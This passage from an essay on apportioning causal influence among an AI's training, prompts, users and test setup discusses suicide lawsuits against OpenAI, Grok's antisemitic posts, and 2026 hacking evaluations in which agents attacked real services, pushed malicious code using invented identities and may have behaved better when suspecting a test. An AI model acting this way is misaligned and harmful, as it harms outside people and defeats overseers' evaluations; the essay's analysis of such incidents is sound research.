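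That wording allows two defences. If his conduct was the whole legal cause, OpenAI would owe nothing. If it was part of the cause, a court could reduce the damages by his percentage of fault, but under California's form of comparative fault, his fault wouldn't rule them out.

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask ChatGPT for advice about suicide or self-harm. This could matter to fault but not to causal influence, because a message has the same effect on a model whether or not a contract forbids it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If that is right, the company's design invited the conduct it now calls misuse. That would be a reason to assign the company more of the fault, but it wouldn't show that Adam's messages made no difference.

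The company's response also mentions his earlier suicidal thoughts and his mental health. A rule like the balanced one could assign this history a large share as background. Luo and colleagues think such a rule fits legal practice better than the equal split. That is doubtful for English and American law, where defendants generally have to take their victims as they find them. A person's vulnerability doesn't by itself reduce what the defendant owes, although damages can be lower if the harm would have happened anyway.

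Many similar cases have followed. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing in federal court and hers in state court, where her case is now grouped with a dozen others. Both estates claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, but in April 2026 he let it continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

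The federal complaint claims that the deaths would not have occurred without Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT. That could be true even if they also required his own actions, just as most of the cancers required both smoking and asbestos. If jurors found him partly at fault, the damages owed to his estate could fall by his percentage of the fault. The damages owed to his mother's estate wouldn't fall in the same way, because his fault isn't hers, and the rules on joint liability would determine how much of his share OpenAI had to pay.

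## Judging accounts of real incidents

After something goes wrong, the company involved usually names a cause, such as a faulty instruction or a badly configured test. This is nearly always a claim that the harm would have been less likely if that one thing had been different, rather than a claim about how much it contributed. The claim can be true whatever part other causes played.

### xAI's statement about Grok

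Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on the social network X can tag it in a post, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the replies that evening and published an explanation at the end of the week.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation. An update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. (An *ablation* removes part of a system to see what changes.) xAI blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) also reproduces: that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and that it should reply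 like a human and keep things engaging.

In its statement, which appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI calls the root cause an update to code "upstream" of the bot and adds that this is "independent of the underlying language model". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed the system prompt "rather than" the model. But "this" refers to the update, and the code that assembles a prompt is separate from the model that receives it. The phrase could reassure businesses that used the same model in other products, if those products never received the three lines. xAI doesn't claim there that a different model would have posted the same things given those lines.

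Ablations on one model can't show how much its training contributed. Suppose someone investigating the office-supply agent has only the version with training B. Removing the urgent wording cuts the probability of an unwanted purchase from 0.60 to 0.05, so the investigator correctly reports that the wording made a difference of 0.55. With the urgent wording, the probability under training A is only 0.06, so training B added 0.54. But the investigator never ran training A, and would have reported the same result if its probability had been 0.57 and training B had added only 0.03.

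The Grok case therefore lacks a comparison with another model, or another version of Grok, given the same three lines and the same posts to answer. The result could easily have been different. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the same coding prompt to GPT-4o with and without training on insecure code, the results differed.

We also can't tell how the three lines worked together. There are eight ways to include or leave out three lines, and xAI doesn't say which it tried. If the posts needed all three lines, removing any one would have stopped them, and each line would look like the whole cause. If any one line had been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, and none would seem to matter. The statement doesn't give the number of test runs or any rates, so we have only xAI's word that the lines mattered.

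### What users and training added

By xAI's account, the three lines interacted with what users wrote by making Grok reinforce "user-triggered leanings", including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Musk likewise said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, so a hateful thread evidently wasn't always necessary. To measure what users' posts added, xAI would have had to compare how often Grok wrote hateful replies in hateful and ordinary threads, with and without the three lines. It published none of those four rates.

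Others, such as The Intercept (2025), blamed the posts on training data full of "social media slop". That data may well have been necessary, but it can't explain why the posts began on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, made a more plausible claim in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that models learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes to Grok made it more likely to reproduce the toxic parts.

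CNN and the Anti-Defamation League each gave the same requests to models from several companies. CNN asked chatbots to write in a white nationalist tone. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*, Grok recognised the subject as sensitive, as the others did, but complied anyway. The Anti-Defamation League later tested six models and, as Gizmodo reports, found Grok the least able to counter antisemitic and extremist claims. Both results suggest that the choice of model matters for this kind of material, but they don't fill the missing cells, because neither test was designed to give every model the three blamed lines.

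Comparing Grok before and after the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the lines either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, from September 2026, compared what six systems told two kinds of user about Nazism, one neutral and one who thought history judged the Nazis too harshly. Grok gave the sympathetic user the strongest condemnation on the scale every time. For every system, the average scores for the two users differed by at most 0.27 points on a scale that goes up to 10. So a user's sympathies now make almost no difference to Grok's answers on this question. That could be because the lines are gone, but xAI says it also rebuilt the surrounding system, and PolitiFact notes that a new model, Grok 4, replaced Grok 3 on 9 July.

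PolitiFact also points to an instruction xAI added over the holiday weekend before the posts, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. According to NPR, xAI removed that instruction on the day of the posts, but it isn't among the three lines in the statement. Perhaps the ablations showed that it wasn't a cause, or perhaps it strengthened the effect of the other three. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) asked xAI in a congressional letter whether its tests before the 4 July update had shown any warning signs. The answer would help separate the causes, since those tests came before the old instructions returned.

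Days later, Grok 4 began giving its surname as Hitler. xAI fixed this by adding another line to the prompt, telling Grok not to trust information on the web about its identity (quoted in Willison, 2025). A new instruction can stop a behaviour whatever started it, so a successful prompt change is weak evidence that the prompt was the original cause.

For July 2025, we can still conclude that the update made the posts much more likely, given that version of Grok and the threads it was answering. We don't know how much the model mattered. xAI trained the model and wrote the prompt, so knowing how much each mattered would not shift any of the influence to another company.

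### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI agents' hacking skills affected people outside the tests. In such a test, an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Evaluators often switch off the filters that normally block hacking, to learn what the model could do without them.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had attacked a real service during a test run with an outside company, Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular, and the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry also attributes the model's internet access to a misconfigured test environment. The claim is true almost by definition, because the implied comparison is with the same model in a properly isolated environment, where it couldn't have reached the service.

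In a letter two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked about other possible causes, including Meta's monitoring and its procedure for approving weaker guardrails. These questions involve comparing the incident with different alternatives than Meta's claim does, so they don't contradict that claim.

To find out what Muse Spark's training added, we would need to know how other models behaved with the same accidental access. A little evidence comes from OpenAI (2026), which reported that its models had also reached the internet during tests at Irregular, although they had been told in their instructions that there was no connection. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. So the problem wasn't limited to Meta's model. But neither company reports how many other runs had the same access and stayed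 within the test, so we can't calculate how often either company's models went outside it.

### Seven models with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published more useful numbers about a failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

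Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. These counts exaggerate how much independent evidence there is, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Counting runs is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions happened in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Runs with an unsanctioned action | Internet access | No internet access |
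|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 9 of 43 (21%) | Not run, but 0 if isolation works |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 1 of 35 (3%) | Not run, but 0 if isolation works |
| **Five other models** | 0 of 44 | Not run, but 0 if isolation works |

Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the disabled filters. He is right that the configuration mattered, since without internet access Mythos 5's rate of actions on the live internet would have fallen from 21% to 0. The model mattered too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 18 percentage points lower under the same general conditions. The attacks can therefore be correctly attributed to the configuration when comparing open with closed access, and to the model when comparing one model with another.

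The interaction is 0.21 − 0.03 − 0 + 0 = 0.18, which is most of the effect. If we start from GPT-5.6 Sol without internet access and open the access first, the configuration accounts for about 14% of the rise to 21%. If we change the model first, the configuration accounts for the whole rise. OpenAI's description, that the testing conditions "combined with" the models' growing capabilities, is vague but doesn't require choosing an order.

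If the two models were equally prone to such actions and every run were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 50. But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left behind by another company's agent, so its one bad run might not have happened without the other model's earlier conduct.

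Some of the agents also received a faulty task description, which implied that they couldn't succeed within the rules. The institute thinks this may have encouraged them to break the rules, though some agents did so with correct instructions. The institute doesn't say in its summary how the faulty descriptions were spread across models. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would have no incidents in nine runs about 39% of the time.

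### The institute's simulations

To get larger samples safely, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which another model plays the outside world. Each agent starts with a difficult hacking task and, usually, a summary of earlier attempts that failed. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, against 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published results for eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

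| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 500 | 60% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 300 | 32% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 200 | 8% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 500 | 7% |
| **Opus 5** | 500 | 1% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 300 | 0.3% |
| **Opus 5.5** | 300 | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 500 | 0% |

With 500 runs each, the difference between 60% and 7% is too large to be chance, so these runs show much better than the original incident that the choice of model matters. The rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the institute designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, and a rate, like a share of variance, depends on the cases in the sample.

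Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about crediting Anthropic's training for the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often and might be behaving well because they recognise the test. Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack a target it took for fake. A rate of zero can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle rather than that the attack would be wrong, so an easier scenario might have produced a higher rate.

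Instructions made a large difference too. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions in early tests and added a sentence to the task saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Because the rate in those ten scenarios was so high to begin with, the same sentence would probably reduce it by less across all 100 scenarios.

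Järviniemi and colleagues also simulated the real incident. They summarised the record of Mythos 5's run up to just before it submitted the malicious code, and had models continue from there. To test the popular explanation that the agent attacked real people because it mistook them for part of the exercise, they added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

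The prohibition therefore made a difference of 88 percentage points, while the extra facts made no detectable difference. Mythos 5 may still have been acting on a false belief, because it sometimes kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite the evidence. But a lack of information doesn't explain the attack. Opus 5.5 started from the same record and never continued the attack in 225 runs.

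So the internet access, the model and the missing prohibition each made a large difference compared with a realistic alternative. The experiments don't show which part of Anthropic's training mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded reasoning that helps to complete a task, whether or not the reasoning is sound. They say their evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

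### Rebuilding an incident with a control

Outsiders can sometimes run the missing comparison themselves. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat an incident report as a causal claim and test it. For a model M, a hazard H and a harm h, they estimate

τ(M) = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation twice, once with tests that used the live database and once with tests that used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it.

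They did this for 96 incidents. The five models they tested made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the blamed cause and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The 1% is unsurprising, because a replication passes their checks only if even a deliberately reckless agent does no harm in the control. The 18% to 33% is more informative, since it shows how often ordinary models make the mistake when the hazard is present. The formula gives a separate answer for each model, so the result for the hazard can be positive even when models differ widely. In this set, the best and worst models differed by 15 percentage points, much less than in the institute's simulations.

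A replication can't recover the original logs, and Wang and colleagues use neutral defaults for details that the reports leave out, such as the system prompt. If those details mattered, the replication tests a slightly different claim. The reports also need checking. Of 253 incident records, Wang and colleagues corrected 76, and 2 conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

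### Questions to put to an incident report

1. **Did an agent do it?** Look for a log, an investigation or a confirmation from someone with access to the system, because a news story may only repeat a guess.
2. **What counts as one case, and out of how many?** Actions, runs and conversations give different totals, and none of them gives a rate without the number of times nothing happened.
3. **What is the alternative?** "The prompt caused it" could mean compared with no prompt, last week's prompt or a prompt that forbids the action.
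4. **What did the investigators change, and what stayed the same?** Whatever stayed the same may have mattered just as much as what they changed.
5. **Which combinations has nobody tried?** The most useful are usually a different model under the same conditions and the same model with a clearer instruction.
6. **Did anything else change at the same time?** If a company replaces the model and the prompt in the same week, later good behaviour doesn't show which of them was at fault.
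7. **Could one run have affected another?** Agents that share accounts, files or a public website are not separate pieces of evidence.
8. **Did the agent treat the test as real?** An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and one that thinks its targets are fake may behave worse.
9. **Who ran the comparison, and can anyone repeat it?** A company that blames a partner or a user has an interest in the answer, so its rates, prompts and number of runs should be open to checking.
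10. **Is the report about influence or fault?** A large difference is not by itself evidence of fault, which depends on what a party knew and what it had a duty to do.

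## Reporting influence without shares

If an investigator runs every missing combination and finds that the causes interact strongly, the results can't be used to assign each cause a share of the effect. They still support several weaker claims about how each layer mattered. Philosophers of science, many of them thinking about genes, have worked out most of the concepts these claims need, none of which requires the numbers for different causes to add up to a total.

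### Being a cause at all

The weakest claim about a layer's influence is that it was a cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, summarise the philosopher James Woodward's precise version of this idea. An *intervention* sets one variable directly and leaves the rest of the causal structure alone. A car's acceleration depends causally on its gas pedal because an intervention on the pedal would change the acceleration. The intervention only has to make a difference in the actual circumstances, so the claim can be true of a working car even though pressing the pedal would do nothing if its connection to the motor were broken.

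When an agent with training B is given an urgent message and makes an unwanted purchase, both layers pass the test, because changing either the training or the wording would have removed most of the risk. That is enough to refute a developer who says the training had nothing to do with the purchase, or an operator who says the same about the wording.

However, the test is too broad, since the stored card, the late delivery and the electricity supply all pass it. It can also miss a cause that had a backup. If Watson was ready to fire, Holmes's shot made no difference to whether Moriarty died. We can often avoid this problem by describing the outcome more narrowly. For example, Holmes's shot did make a difference to whether Moriarty died from *Holmes's* bullet.

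### A difference for each setting

A more informative report gives the size of the difference one layer makes, compared with a stated alternative, for each setting of the other layer. The urgent instruction adds 0.04 to the probability of an unwanted purchase under training A and 0.55 under training B. Reporting only the average, 0.295, would be misleading because the effect is not close to that size under either training.

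Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, argues that causal claims convey information about a function that gives the probability of the effect for each state of the cause. On this view, "urgent messages cause unwanted purchases" partly describes the four-cell table, and a report that prints the table leaves nothing out. Hitchcock started from the trouble other theories have with disjunctive factors, which lump different cases together. "Not urgent" is such a factor because it covers both plain requests and requests that forbid purchases, so the difference urgency makes depends on how many of each the comparison contains. The remedy is to name one alternative or to report several separately.

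Each of these differences applies only if the rest of the background stays the same, and their number grows quickly as layers are added. With *k* layers and two versions of each, there are k × 2^(k−1) differences, which is 4 for two layers, 12 for three and 80 for five. Few people will read 80 numbers, so a report on a large experiment needs a summary.

### A ranking that holds in every setting

Sometimes one version of a layer does better than another in every setting. Training A leads to fewer unwanted purchases than training B whether the user writes plainly (0.02 against 0.05) or urgently (0.06 against 0.60). A developer can call A safer in this respect without knowing which of these two messages a user will send. The ranking is the same in probabilities and in log-odds.

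This kind of ranking fails when there is a crossover. In the earlier example of a written rule about a stored card, the new model makes more unapproved purchases than the old one when there is no rule (0.40 against 0.10), but fewer when there is one (0.15 against 0.30). Neither model is safer in general, so we can only say that the old model is safer without the rule and the new model is safer with it.

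Ranking the layers themselves is harder. Northcott compares two causes by taking the effect of each without the other. By that test the urgent message beats training B by 0.01, and its lead is the same when we add each change on top of the other. This is no coincidence, because

(y01 − y00) − (y10 − y00) = y01 − y10

(y11 − y10) − (y11 − y01) = y01 − y10

If neither the new model nor the rule ever lowers the probability, the one with the larger effect alone also has the larger effect when added to the other, however strongly they interact. If there is a crossover, meaning that a change raises the probability in one setting and lowers it in another, the order can reverse. For example, starting from the old model with no rule, switching to the new model changes the probability by 0.30 and adding the rule changes it by 0.20. Starting from the new model with the rule, going back to the old model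 changes it by 0.15 and dropping the rule changes it by 0.25.

Even a ranking that holds in every setting may be hardly worth reporting if the margin is small. For the office-supply agent, the wording mattered more than the training by only one percentage point. A tester would need about 8,000 runs in each of the two cells to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### The range from smallest to largest

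The simplest way to summarize a long list of differences is to give the smallest and the largest. The urgent wording adds between 0.04 and 0.55, and training B adds between 0.03 and 0.54. Each range is 0.51 wide, which is the size of the interaction. The ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't support the claim that either layer generally matters much more than the other. To support it, we would want the smallest difference from one layer to be larger than the largest difference from the other.

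A range also shows when an effect can differ in direction. Adding the written rule changes the probability of an unapproved purchase by between −0.25 and +0.20, depending on the model. A reader who sees this range knows to find out which model the agent runs on before relying on the rule.

The range covers only the settings that someone tested, and testing more of them can widen it but never narrow it. Chance also widens it. Suppose a tester measures the effect of urgent wording with 20 different system prompts, using 100 runs for each combination of wording and prompt, and the true effect is the same with every prompt. If about 15% of runs end in a purchase, the smallest and largest estimates will typically be about 0.19 apart. A wide range from a small experiment may therefore be mostly noise. Reporting which setting produced each end of the range lets others run those settings again.

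### Stability across backgrounds

Woodward calls a causal relationship *stable* to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate this with an invented gene that makes people take risks. Mary, who has the gene, went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only of people who can afford it and live near a place to do it, whereas "the gene causes risk-taking" is true wherever there is some risk to take. The claim about risk-taking is more stable and seems to be a much better explanation of what Mary did.

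*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, an example much like that of the red-haired children. The connection between genes and illiteracy in that society is unstable because it would disappear if everyone went to school.

A claim that an effect is stable needs to specify the backgrounds compared and the smallest increase that counts as an effect. Urgent wording raises the probability that the office-supply agent makes an unwanted purchase under both trainings, so the direction of the effect is stable across the two. But if we count only increases of at least 0.10, the effect exists under training B and not under training A.

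Stability differs from average strength. Suppose another message, in which the user threatens to complain, adds 0.295 under either training. Its average effect equals that of the urgent message, but an operator who doesn't know which training next year's model will have can predict only the threat's effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer explanations that hold throughout a population to ones that hold strongly in some parts and not at all in others, even at equal average strength. They also point out that an unstable relationship can look strong everywhere by accident. If every office happened to have an agent with training B, company records would show urgent messages leading to purchases in every office until one switched to training A.

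There are two ways to make an unstable claim more stable. Blanchard and colleagues call one of them *breadth*, which means finding a claim that holds in more circumstances, such as one about risk-taking instead of bungee-jumping. "Urgent wording makes this agent do things nobody asked for" might be broader than a claim about purchases, since an agent without a card can still send emails nobody asked for. The other, *guidance*, means putting a necessary condition into the claim. For example, high cholesterol causes heart disease only if it is the low-density kind. Specifying low-density cholesterol doesn't make the claim hold in more circumstances, but it rules out an important one in which the claim failed. "Urgent wording causes unwanted purchases in agents with training B" has the same advantage. Guidance is probably more useful to an operator, because it identifies the agents to worry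 about.

It is easy to tell which of two causes is more stable only if one has its effect in every background where the other does, and in some others. When the two sets of backgrounds only partly overlap, we need a way to count the backgrounds and weigh their importance. Otherwise, a tester could make almost any effect look stable by adding dozens of nearly identical system prompts where it occurs.

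### Causal specificity

A dimmer and a toggle switch both change the light in a room, but the dimmer gives finer control. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, describes how Waters and Woodward used this idea, *causal specificity*, to explain why biologists single out DNA among all the things a cell needs to make a protein. Changing the DNA sequence can produce a huge number of different proteins. The enzymes that help build proteins are just as necessary, but they seem to give much less control over which protein the cell makes.

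Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a number with the help of information theory. The measure starts from *entropy*, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is then

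I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

This is how much our uncertainty about the effect falls, on average, when we learn which version of the cause someone has set. The hat on the C means that someone sets the cause by intervention, which avoids confounding.

If plain and urgent instructions are equally likely, an agent with training B makes an unwanted purchase in 32.5% of runs, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.910 bits. The entropy is 0.286 bits when we know the instruction was plain and 0.971 when we know it was urgent. These average 0.629, so the instruction provides 0.910 − 0.629 = 0.28 bits of information about the outcome. Under training A, the same calculation gives 0.242 − 0.234 = 0.008 bits. The developer's choice of training therefore determines how much the user's wording influences purchases, and by this measure the influence is about 36 times as large under B as under A.

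The same calculation works in the other direction. If the two trainings are equally likely, training carries 0.005 bits about the outcome when users write plainly and 0.27 bits when they write urgently. So the users' wording also sets how much the choice of training matters. The measure treats the two layers alike, so if it seems more natural to say that the developer sets the user's influence, the reason must come from something else, such as the role each layer plays.

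Specificity also ignores what anyone wanted, so an agent that always did the opposite of what users asked would score as high as a perfectly obedient one. Small experiments tend to exaggerate it too. With 50 runs for each wording, chance alone adds about 0.007 bits on average, almost as much as the figure for training A.

A yes-or-no outcome can never yield more than 1 bit, so measuring influence in bits can't distinguish fine control from on-off control unless the outcome has more possibilities. Suppose, in another invented case, that the operator either allows or forbids purchases, the user asks for one of eight kinds of paper, and the agent follows both perfectly. If all eight kinds are equally likely and purchases are allowed, the user's request carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about what the agent does. If purchases are forbidden, it carries none. The operator's setting carries at most 1 bit.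 It would be odd to conclude that the user has three times as much influence, since the user only chooses which paper to buy and the operator can block any purchase.

Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, warns that "specificity" can refer to at least two concepts and that existing measures mostly capture one of them. The usual measure concerns fine control, while his concerns how close the versions of the cause and effect come to matching one to one. Suppose users can phrase the request for each kind of paper in four equally likely ways. The request still carries 3 bits about the purchase. But someone working backwards from the purchase can't tell which of the four phrasings the user chose, and variation of information counts the resulting 2 bits of uncertainty about the cause. Those bits would matter to an investigator trying to reconstruct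 a lost message, but probably not to an operator deciding what to let users control.

### Does specificity just depend on the mix?

The main objection to specificity is that it depends on how often each version of the cause occurs. Lewontin raised the same objection to shares of variance. Griffiths and colleagues themselves show that specificity is not well defined until someone chooses a probability distribution for those versions. If only one request in a hundred is urgent, the instruction carries 0.016 bits under training B instead of 0.28, although the agent responds to each message as before.

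The choice can also reverse a comparison between layers. Suppose half the requests go to training B and 95% of requests are urgent. If we average over the other layer each time, training carries 0.25 bits and the instruction 0.019. If instead 95% of requests go to training B and half are urgent, training carries 0.018 bits and the instruction 0.26. The developer's lawyer and the user's lawyer could therefore dispute these figures as much as they did shares of variance.

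One reply is to use the actual frequencies. Griffiths and colleagues did something close to this for DSCAM, a fruit-fly gene. Before the fly's cells make a protein from the gene, they cut its RNA copy and join some of the pieces together. This is called *splicing*, and they can do it in 38,016 ways. The nerve cells in one fly's brain have the same DNA but splice the RNA differently, so in that population splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016 = 15.2 bits and DNA has none. Weber objects that such values depend so heavily on context that they are difficult to compare across cases. He adds that the 15.2 bits don't really describe the actual population, because Griffiths and colleagues lacked data on how common each variant is and treated them all as equally common.

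If we went to the other extreme and included every physically possible version of a cause, we would have to include what Weber calls "mad" possibilities, such as splicing machinery that changes its target after every cut. No fly will ever have such machinery, but it could produce a vast number of extra variants.

Weber proposes counting only *relevant potential variation*. In biology, this means versions of the cause that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. By this count, DNA does much better. Allowing just two of a protein's 333 building blocks to change gives about 24 bits, more than the splicing of DSCAM does.

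This is good advice for choosing which versions to include. For an agent, the relevant messages are ones that real users might send, and the relevant trainings are ones that the developer could have released with the agent still able to do its job. Relevance also depends on the purpose. A string of nonsense characters may be a mad possibility in an office but a realistic one if strangers can write to the agent and want to trick it. The choice of population matters too. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* says that a cause that makes an actual difference may do so in the natural population that an experiment represents, and need not do so in the experimental population. For example, training varies among the agents on the market even if a test uses only training B.

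Weber's proposal doesn't determine how likely each relevant variant is. He treats them as equally likely, so the result depends on how we list them. If a tester writes one plain request and nine urgent ones, and the agent treats the urgent ones alike, equal weights make 90% of requests urgent. This lowers the instruction's information under training B from 0.28 bits to 0.09.

A better reply is to look for claims that hold for any mix of messages. Communication engineers use the *capacity*, which is the most information that any mix would give. It is 0.284 bits under training B, reached when about 45% of requests are urgent, and 0.008 bits under training A. We can also compare the trainings on the same mix. For any mix that contains both kinds of message, the wording carries more than 30 times as much information under B as under A. So the objection counts against quoting 0.28 bits as a fixed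 property of the agent and against using specificity to rank the layers, but not against the claim that training B makes purchases depend far more on how the user writes.

### Setting options and selecting among them

The remaining notion is a cause's role, meaning what the cause does to help produce the effect. In Tabery's terms, describing a role answers a "how?" question like Hogben's, not a "how much?" question like Fisher's, so a role has no size.

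Biologists distinguish *permissive* from *instructive* causes. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses cases in which a simple switch, such as the presence of one protein, sets off the formation of an entire body part. The protein is said to merely permit the process, since the details of the body part come from elsewhere. An operator's permission for an AI agent to buy things is permissive in much the same way, while a user's instruction to buy a particular brand of paper is an instructive cause.

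The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between *triggering* and *structuring* causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The electrician's work is a structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of opening a gate. In the office-supply case, the urgent message triggered the purchase, and training B is a structuring cause, because it explains why this agent responds to urgency by buying things. The developer's lawyer and the user's lawyer could both accept this description, whatever they think about percentages.

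This assumes that we can separate making an arrangement from using it on a particular occasion. That is usually easy with training, because the weights normally stay the same during a conversation. But instructions from the same layer can play either role. A system prompt that requires approval for purchases helps structure how the agent responds to later requests, while one that tells the agent to check the stock and reorder paper can trigger an order by itself. A user who writes in the morning that every delay today is an emergency helps structure what the agent does that afternoon. So it is safer to assign a role to a particular sentence or piece of training than to a whole layer.

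Some causes also coordinate several effects. Weber, in *Coherent Causal Control*, gives the example of insulin, which makes organs take up sugar, helps the body make fat and slows the breakdown of fat. Together, these effects put the body into an energy-storing state. Insulin wouldn't do this if it stimulated both the making and the breakdown of fat. Personas seem to work similarly in language models. The short political personas that Bućan and colleagues used shifted a model's answers across a whole questionnaire. Measuring specificity for one answer at a time would miss this coordination.

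A cause's role doesn't show whether it was more important than another cause. The electrician who wired the doorbell didn't contribute more or less to the ring than the visitor who pressed it. Structuring causes may seem to matter more because they last longer and affect more cases, as a developer's training affects every user. If so, we can count those cases and report the number directly.

### Choosing a notion for the purpose

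Most people who ask for a share want to measure influence, choose what to change or assign blame, and different notions serve these purposes:

| Purpose | Notions that help | What else the report needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Measuring influence** | The difference for each setting, the range, stability, and specificity if the outcome has many versions | The alternatives, the backgrounds tested and the mix of cases |
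| **Choosing what to change** | The difference from the present state, a ranking that holds in every setting, and stability | Who can make each change, what it costs and whether it can undo the harm |
| **Assigning blame** | Being a cause at all, role, and the difference compared with what a party should have done | What each party knew, promised and had a duty to do |

Stability is especially important when choosing a fix, because an operator may keep a system prompt through several updates of the model. Reversibility matters too, since rewriting the urgent message makes the next unwanted purchase less likely but doesn't undo the delivery of paper that has already arrived.

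Specificity is a poor guide to blame. The user's wording controls purchases much more under training B than under training A, but the user has no reason to know that. If anything, the high specificity under training B is a reason to ask whether the developer knew how strongly the agent reacted to urgency and warned anyone. The *role* column needs similar care in arguments about blame, since a party can structure an agent's behaviour innocently or trigger it on purpose.

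If the testers had run each combination in the office-supply example 100 times and observed exactly the rates in the table, a short report could read:

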